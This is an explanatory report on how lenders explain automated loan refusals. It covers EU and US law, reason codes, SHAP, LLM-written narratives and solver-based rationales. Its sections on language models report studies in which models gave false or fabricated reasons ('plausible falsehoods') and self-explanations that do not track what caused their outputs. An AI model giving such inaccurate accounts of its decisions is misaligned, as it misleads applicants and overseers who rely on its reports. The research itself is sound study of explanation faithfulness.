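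These rankings show which model tends to win, but not by how much. Both leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Erickson and colleagues equate a 400-point lead with ten expected wins for every loss. A model that narrowly beats its rival on every dataset gets the same rating as one that wins by a wide margin. Opaque models can therefore dominate the leaderboard even when a readable one is nearly as accurate on a given lender's data.

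It no longer looks true that readable models match the best opaque ones across tabular data in general. Recent results fit better with Rudin's more careful claim that a trade-off between readability and accuracy is not inevitable and is often small. General rankings also don't help much in choosing a readable model. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found a fairly clear order for predicting quantities, with EBMs and searches for short mathematical formulas in the lead. They found no stable order for sorting cases into two classes, such as loans that will be repaid and loans that won't, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lender would have to test several readable models and an opaque one on its own records to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. Some researchers are trying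 to avoid having to choose between readability and accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs an additive model, with a curve for each feature that the lender could inspect before using the model.

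## What the law requires people to be told

The laws discussed here set out who must give the applicant an explanation, when, and what it must contain. The lender chooses how to meet these requirements, and none of the laws obliges it to use SHAP, LIME or a readable model. In the EU, the relevant laws for the loan refusal are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. In the United States, the main duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its detailed rules, Regulation B. California has added its own rules on automated decisions.

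| Rule | Who must explain | When | What they must explain | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | on request, if no human took a meaningful part in a significant decision | the procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and the result | both |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | the lender | on request, if the credit assessment involved automated processing | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | both |
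| AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation using the AI system | on request, after a harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | mainly a decision rationale |
| ECOA and Regulation B | the lender | after any refusal, automated or not | the specific principal reasons | decision rationale |
| California's rules | the business using the technology | on request, if technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision | the logic, the outcome and how the business used the output | both |

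### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR binds every *controller*, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process people's data. Article 22 forbids a controller to make a decision solely by automated means if it has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

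Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions an explanation, but Article 22 does not, and recitals only guide interpretation. The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, along with their significance and likely consequences. The controller normally has a month to answer a request. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information around the time the controller obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain.

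These few words have led to much litigation. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Metikoš and Ausloos, reviews cases from courts and data-protection authorities across the EU. The cases raised questions about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against competing interests. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has now answered many of these questions in two judgments.

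### Scores bought from someone else

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other clients. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

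On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to explain the score to her. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision and so owed her no explanation, and the lender could not give one because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at a score. The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly, so that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

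This can split an explanation between two firms. Suppose the invented lender had bought the applicant's score of 38 from an agency. The agency would have to explain the score, but it might not know that the lender's cut-off is 60 or that the lender also rejects anyone already in default. The applicant would need to ask the lender about those rules. Whether the ruling applies also depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. If an employee at the lender really weighs it against other evidence, the agency can argue that the score did not play the determining role the ruling requires.

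### What an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court held that the agency had not told her enough. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already complied, although it had sent CK nothing new.

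CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account. There was reason to doubt it, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment that lost her the contract.

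The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the processing is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. They can do neither unless they understand the reasons for it, and most people could not get those reasons from a formula.

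So the right requires a model explanation rewritten for the person it concerns. This is easier for the invented lender, because its formula has only a few terms and the data scientist's one-sentence account of it is already fairly readable. But the lender should probably add the cut-off, because a score of 38 means little to the applicant until she knows that she needed more than 60.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the lender could say that the applicant would have received the loan if their credit use had been low and they had made no late payments.

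Following this hint may not be enough, though, because the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and this counterfactual leaves out income. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the controller used the data. If the lender also told the applicant that low credit use and a higher income would have been enough, the two statements would at least name all three features, but they still would not reveal the combination penalty.

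### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

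The words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand that post hoc explanations be faithful, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not meet them. It is much less clear how the person affected could find out that an explanation was unfaithful. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if controllers could send people incorrect information without anyone being able to tell. The CJEU replied that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, and that the agency must explain any difference between the result it reported to CK and the one it gave the phone company. It did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to what she would need to test the explanation herself. Most of the checking therefore falls to courts and regulators, who can see material that the applicant cannot.

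National courts have begun to apply the rulings. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. In April 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority published draft guidance that would require organisations to provide two forms of explanation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation*. PPC Land says the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations, which resembles the distinction between global and local model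 explanations.

### The fine on Uber

Uber is appealing the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that brings national regulators together, confirms the Dutch data protection authority's fine and Uber's appeal. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or customer ratings that were too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

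The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The deactivations were automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The EDPB summary dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020 to 2022. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

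The authority fined Uber €825 million for breaching Article 22, the prohibition itself, and Article 13, the duty to inform people in advance. It did not penalise Uber for giving an inadequate answer to a driver who had asked for an explanation under Article 15. PPC Land points out that the published summary does not divide the sum between the two breaches. Because there was no human involvement at all, we cannot tell from the case how much involvement would have taken the deactivations outside Article 22.

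In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land. The proposal would make clear that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The UK has already loosened its version. Rijo reports that since February 2026 UK law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

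### The Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR right leaves a large gap in lending. If an employee seriously considers an applicant's score before refusing her, the decision is not solely automated, and the lender can argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not require it to explain the logic.

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit closes most of the gap. Its rules, which each member state must write into national law, apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers every creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The lender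 must tell her about these rights.

The wording requires both kinds of explanation. Explaining the "logic" of the processing means describing the model, and only someone who knows what the lender did with the score can explain its "effects on the decision". The duty falls on the lender alone, so a lender that buys scores will need enough information from the agency to explain them. The CJEU found that lenders generally lack this information.

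### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a *deployer* (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

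The deployer must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's "main elements", under the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. This is closer to a decision rationale than to a model explanation. It should include an employee's own reasons for refusing the applicant, even if they were never in the model. But a lender could perhaps describe its model's role without saying much about how the model reached 38. The article does not define "main elements", and Metikoš and Ausloos argue that GDPR case law can help settle what the term means in practice.

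The right in Article 86 applies from the Act's general start date, which the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 by moving the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The postponement does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

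Article 86 formally applies already, but in practice it probably has nothing to apply to yet, because Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the annex exists whether or not Article 6(2) has started to apply.

This reply is hard to defend under the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was in service before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers the organisation operating it only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Any system used to turn somebody down before 2 December 2027 was already in service by then. So the most likely reading is that nobody can rely on Article 86 against a lender until that date.

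Even afterwards, a lender that keeps an old scoring model without significantly changing its design may stay outside the Act. However, the European Union text requires providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86(3) raises a separate problem for credit because it limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not otherwise provide one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only to people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive narrows Article 86 further for consumer loans, because the directive covers decisions in which a human took part.

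Article 86 can still apply to some credit decisions, because Article 86(3) removes the right only "to the extent" that another law provides it, and creditworthiness systems remain on the Annex III list. For example, a self-employed plumber might apply for a business loan and be turned down by a lender's employee who relied on an AI score. The plumber is not acting as a consumer, so the Directive does not help, and the employee's involvement may defeat a GDPR claim. Article 86 would then be the plumber's best route to an explanation. It would add little for a consumer like the applicant in the earlier example, except perhaps where the main elements of the decision lay outside the credit assessment.

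### Principal reasons in US lending

Under US law (ECOA and Regulation B), a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice* that either gives the specific, principal reasons or tells her that she can request them. These requirements apply whether a model, an employee or both made the decision.

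Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 38 and needed more than 60" would be true of the invented refusal but would not be enough. The lender has to name the factors behind the score, such as the applicant's income, her use of existing credit and her late payments.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. A notice can therefore satisfy US law without telling her that credit use counted against her more than late payments, that the model penalises a combination of factors, or which changes would have got her the loan, so it may be of little use for recourse.

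The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see its connection to creditworthiness. For example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it was an actual reason for the refusal. US law thus puts the faithfulness of a reason ahead of its plausibility. It does not require the lender to justify the decision, though some writers think it should.

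The commentary gives lenders some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. They may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed, or use another method that gives similar results. The choice of comparison group can change the reasons, just as the choice of baseline can change a Shapley value. If most people just above the invented lender's cut-off had low incomes, comparing the applicant with them could remove income from the letter.

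Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a bought-in credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary on Regulation B, this list does not replace the reasons for the refusal. US law therefore separates the explanation of a score from the explanation of what the lender did with it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding the model is no defence. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot just tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm turns down an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would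 probably not be an acceptable reason. Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them without rewriting the regulation. The duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

### State rules on automated decisions

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology received final approval in September 2025, and businesses' duties under them begin on 1 January 2027, as Rijo reports. The rules extend beyond credit to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and loans. On request, a business must explain in plain language the logic the technology used to turn the person's data into an output, what the outcome was, and how the business used the output to reach it. This explanation is broader than the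 one Regulation B requires and resembles the one in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

Under California's privacy statute, borrowers may be told less than job applicants or tenants, because the statute exempts personal information already covered by the federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A California bank's main duty to the woman with a score of 38 would still be to give her the principal reasons. Colorado's statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on the same day as the California duties.

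## How stated reasons are produced from a model

The law sets out what a refusal letter must contain, but the lender still has to turn the model's decision into written reasons. It can attach standard phrases to the largest attributions, or have a language model rewrite the attributions as prose. It can also let a language model assess the application and write its own reasons, or decide by explicit rules and report how they applied. All of these methods can leave out part of how the decision was made, and some can add reasons that played no part in it.

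### Reason codes

A *reason code* is a standard phrase that a lender attaches to a factor in its model, such as "too many recent credit inquiries". Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for choosing the reasons when the model is complex. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. It has four steps:

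1. Choose a reference, meaning a set of feature values that would have got a loan.
2. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as several counts of overdue accounts.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the refused applicant's output and the reference's output among the groups.
4. Name the groups with the largest shares in the notice.

When two features interact, each gets half of the joint effect, as with the combination penalty in the loan example.

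Grouping can change which reasons the applicant sees. In a demonstration on simulated credit-card data, one refused applicant had an 86% predicted risk of default. The number of accounts overdue in the past year made up 31% of the gap, the amount overdue 29%, and a short credit history 27%. A notice with two reasons would have described the same problem twice and left out the credit history. After Nair and colleagues grouped the measures of overdue debt, these accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history came second with 30%. (The shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.)

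Grouping also creates difficulties. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its features' values. If a model had a penalty for three problems occurring together, each problem would get a third of it. But if the lender grouped two of them, the group would get half of the penalty instead of two thirds. A large share for a group of credit-card features also doesn't reveal whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation, so the lender still has to work out which one to name. It can't simply guess, because the commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. (The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on complex models in 2025, as Shanklin and colleagues report, but this requirement remains.)

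For the applicant in the loan example, the largest shares with a problem-free reference are 14 points for credit use and 12 for income. A two-reason notice would tell her that her use of existing credit is too high and her income too low. Both reasons are true, and if she fixed both problems she would score 64 and get the loan. But the notice omits a good deal:

- Her late payments, which cost her 6 points. She could fix these instead of her income and still get the loan.
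- The reference, so she doesn't know whom the lender compared her with.
- The extra penalty for combining low income with high credit use.
- Her score and the cut-off, so she can't tell how far she fell short or that fixing only one of the two problems would not be enough.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. One of the methods suggested in the Regulation B commentary also compares her with people who only just passed. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the cut-off, but their demonstration used one with a 1.6% risk of default when the cut-off was 25%.

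The lender's choice of comparison applicant can change the reasons it gives, even when the applicants it chooses from are near the cut-off. In the loan example, two approved applicants score 62 and 64. The first has a low income and the second has late payments. If the lender compares the refused applicant with the first, it will list credit use and late payments as its reasons, but if it compares her with the second, it will list credit use and income. She could get a loan by improving on either pair, but the notice would include only one.

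Splitting joint effects in half can also hide the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, while overdue accounts add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. An even split gives the first two factors 2 each, so a two-reason notice names overdue accounts and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much each correction would lower the score doesn't always work either. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would get a value of zero.

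Nair and colleagues also think that the need to give reasons should influence how lenders build their models. Predicted risk should never fall because a customer has more overdue accounts, and it should change gradually as features such as income change. Otherwise two almost identical applicants on either side of a cutoff can have very different predicted risks, which the lender could not justify to them. By this standard the invented lender should not treat low income as a yes-or-no feature, since earning slightly less than the cutoff raises an applicant's predicted risk as much as earning nothing.

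### Attributions rewritten as prose

Shapley values mean little to most applicants, so researchers have tried using language models to turn them into readable explanations. Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a model's prediction together with SHAP values or a counterfactual and asked for a narrative. Zytek and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, supplied sample texts to guide the style and added a second component to grade the narratives.

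The language model needs more than the attributions to write a coherent explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) also gave it the applicant's data, the averages among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the decision threshold. One resulting letter described a German applicant's 48-month loan as "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. This comparison is helpful, but the SHAP values may be based on a different one.

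Language models also add reasons why a feature should matter. Suppose the applicant's letter said that late payments suggest difficulty managing money. Nobody could check this against the Shapley values, which only show that late payments lost her 6 points. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2024) therefore treats such assumptions separately from claims that a program can check. It tried to assess the assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports that this did not work once the assumptions were part of a full paragraph.

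The checkable claims concern a feature's value, its sign (whether it counted for or against the person) and its rank in importance. He and Martens started with explanations by a DeepSeek model for 100 cases, each covering four features. On average 99% of the values, 96% of the signs and about 90% of the ranks were correct, but 30 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. Each text makes up to twelve such claims, so even low error rates add up. (The researchers deliberately used the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement.)

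They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract the claims from each text, used a simple program to check them against the SHAP table, and had Claude revise any text that contained errors. The number of faulty texts fell to 6 and then to 3. In versions of the system that also revised the prose for flow, the ranks became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

Van den Bulck and colleagues compared five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs, schoolwork and law school admission. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct.

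| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

The expensive models were much more reliable than the small ones, but a lender sending thousands of letters might be tempted to use the small ones. Stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, so its best results probably understate what a lender could achieve now.

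In 86% of the sign errors, the text gave something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, the German credit model treated the lack of a checking account as a good sign, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". They are especially hard for the recipient to spot because they match what most people expect a lender to think.

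Language models also produced unfounded reasons when the table contained none. In a third of the school cases, the three most important features all favoured a prediction of passing. Two of the models then described these strengths as risks, writing to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A more accurate letter would have explained that the study's cut-off for assigning students to remedial classes was a 10% predicted risk of failing.

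Such mistakes can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini nearly always described one to five years of work experience as a weakness when the model being explained had counted it as a strength. More women than men had this much experience. As a result, the text had the right sign for the most important feature for only 37% of women and 70% of men.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups. When Claude knew the race of law school applicants, however, it told 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role. The texts had a 250-word limit, and those with this disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

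All these scores measure agreement with the SHAP table, so an explanation can score perfectly and still be incomplete. If the loan applicant's letter reproduced −12, −14 and −6, it would still leave out the combination penalty.

### Reasons a language model writes for its own decision

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The model may write its reasoning before the answer, in a *chain of thought*, or explain its answer only if asked afterwards. Either way, there is no attribution table to check the reasons against.

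The reasons a language model gives for an output need not describe what caused it. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When someone asks why it refused a loan applicant, the preceding text includes the applicant's file and the refusal, and the model produces a likely continuation. Its training data contain many explanations of refused loans, so it can write a convincing one without any record of the calculations that led to this refusal.

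A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the file, including details the reasoning never mentions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites evidence that a model's answer is sometimes fixed before the model has written much of its reasoning.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) suggests that language models can give mistaken reasons because they rely on associations with the names of features. When models classified financial records, some of the effects they reported for features were the opposite of those SHAP found. A model might therefore cite the applicant's late payments as a reason for a negative recommendation because the phrase sounds bad, even if the payments had little effect on the recommendation.

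Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, generating a rationale for it and explaining it. The paper is about language models' accounts of human choices, but the distinction also applies to a model's account of its own output. Correct predictions show that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, and plausible accounts show that it can write rationales, but an account explains a decision only if it tracks what produced or shaped it. A system could predict choices accurately with one component and write persuasive reasons for them with another, without explaining the choices.

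Wang would therefore require more evidence before calling an account an explanation. Suppose a language model recommends refusing the applicant a loan and writes that her income is too low. The lender would first have to state the claim precisely, for example that she would have got the loan with a higher income. It could then raise the income in her file, rerun the model and see whether the recommendation changes.

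The lender should also give the applicant's file and the refusal to another language model that had no part in the decision, and ask it to explain the refusal. If its reasons are just as convincing, the lender can't take the original reasons to be the real ones because they are convincing. If the original reasons pass these tests, the lender has learned something about this applicant and this kind of claim, but not that the original model's reasons are reliable in general.

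An employee's stated reasons may also be wrong. Wang notes that people may lack insight into what shaped their judgements, and can give convincing reasons for a choice even after experimenters have secretly altered its outcome. But a lender can rerun a model on altered files as often as it likes, whereas an employee given an altered file will remember the original case.

### Decisions derived from explicit rules

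A different approach is to derive the decision from written rules, so that the stated reasons are a record of the derivation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials this way. VERDICT uses language models to read and write, but the decision comes from a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

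1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula.
2. A language model looks in the patient's record for the facts that the formula needs. If a fact is missing, a written policy may supply a default value. Otherwise the fact stays unresolved.
3. The solver checks whether the formula and the known facts are compatible. If they are, the patient is eligible.
4. For an eligible patient, the solver lists the values it assumed for unresolved facts and finds the smallest change that would make the patient ineligible. For an ineligible patient, it finds the smallest change that would make them eligible.
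5. A language model puts the results into prose without changing the decision.

The paper calls the changes in the fourth step "pivotal conditions". To find them, the solver treats the entry criteria as fixed and the patient's facts as preferences, then satisfies as many of these preferences as it can. The facts it drops are the ones that would need to change.

The invented lender could put its formula and cut-off directly into the solver. With her three problems, the applicant cannot score above 60, so the lender refuses her. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is to two facts, her credit use and either her income or her late payments. The search returns only one of these pairs, even though both are equally small.

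An applicant with a low income and low credit use, whose payment record is missing, scores 62 if she has no late payments and 56 if she has them. If the lender has no policy for missing payment records, the solver approves her and lists "no late payments" as an assumption. This makes sense for a clinical trial, where staff can check the missing facts when they screen the patient in person. A lender might prefer a stricter policy, but it would have to write that policy down, and the applicant could then see that the policy had affected her.

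Deriving decisions in this way did not reduce accuracy. With GPT-4.1, VERDICT agreed with the reference answer for 90.2% of 552 patient–trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best alternative, which asked the same model for a decision directly. A panel of GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers, and a clinician checked a sample. On 363 pairs with human judgements, VERDICT reached 83.8% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 73% for another system that used a solver.

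The solver also applies the policy on missing data consistently once it has the right inputs. Language models that decided directly made the decision the policy required in at most 81% of cases, even when they were given a value for each missing fact. One clinician compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two other systems, in 16 pairs per system. The clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 pairs against one system, with three ties, and in 11 pairs against the other, with two ties.

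Preferences don't show whether the reasons were faithful, so the researchers also edited the records of rejected patients to remove the stated obstacles and ran each system again. VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3% of cases, while the systems that relied on a language model's judgement did so in 26.6% to 65.0%. Asking one of these systems which changes would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

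A stated reason can fail this test and still be true. A letter that named only the loan applicant's credit use would also fail, because she has a second problem to fix.

If the facts reach the solver unchanged, altering the pivotal conditions always reverses VERDICT's decision. The lower rate in practice mainly reflects errors in editing the records and rereading them. This rate is also uncertain, because language models made and screened the edits. A clinician judged only 7 of 15 sampled edits for VERDICT to be valid. Adjusting for this gave a rate of 80.9%, with a confidence interval from 56% to 95%. The experiment did not test whether eligible patients would become ineligible when their pivotal conditions changed.

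The main weakness is the translation into logic. In an audit by another language model, the translations of 94.3% of 348 entry criteria were fully correct. But in at least 4 of 40 trials, the translation lost part of a numerical range, such as by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The solver would then correctly derive from the wrong rule that a 70-year-old meets the age requirement. The paper warns that readers may check the extracted facts less carefully because the rationale looks like a formal proof.

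But translation errors changed only 10 of the 363 decisions. Over half of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the human judgements came from how it filled in missing information. Choosing how to handle missing information is partly a value judgement, since a strict policy will exclude more patients with sparse records. The patient records in both datasets were synthetic, and real ones are longer and often contain contradictions.

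VERDICT also needs written rules to start from. Clinical trials have entry criteria that doctors wrote for medical reasons, whereas a lender's model may contain whatever patterns an algorithm found in old loans. A correct derivation from such a model would not by itself justify refusing a loan.

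## Arguments over whether explanations make decision makers accountable

A lender can produce reasons for refusing a loan in several ways, some of which give accurate reasons. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether giving applicants these reasons makes the lender more accountable to them. Some think nobody can hold an institution to account without being given reasons. Others would put the effort into testing models and hearing appeals, and some worry that explanations can weaken accountability.

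### Planning and self-defence

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022) draws on cases like this in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, adapt to them, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. This interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid.

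Vredenburgh adds that this interest creates a right to explanations only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives would and impose no burden that someone could reasonably refuse to bear.

Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the decision maker's rules and its main reasons for having them, so that they can object. To plan, they also need to know what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward. Vredenburgh does not ask for an account of how a model processed one person's file. The applicant who scored 38 would learn why her lender treats low income combined with high credit use as a special risk, and what tends to make people repay their loans.

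Critics might reply that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. Kyle Behm, the rejected job applicant whose case Huang and Grote also discuss, never received one. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people would have known what to do with that evidence. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer over her credit score probably won't know that the employer used it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful sign of it.

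Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that organisations can supply the right kind. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she was rejected because she lacked a long loan history. She still doesn't know whether loan history counts because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it tends to go with being well off, which would be less fair. She needs the reason behind the factor, and a model has no reasons. Taylor compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company may have reasons of its own, but making it disclose them would subject it to more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced.

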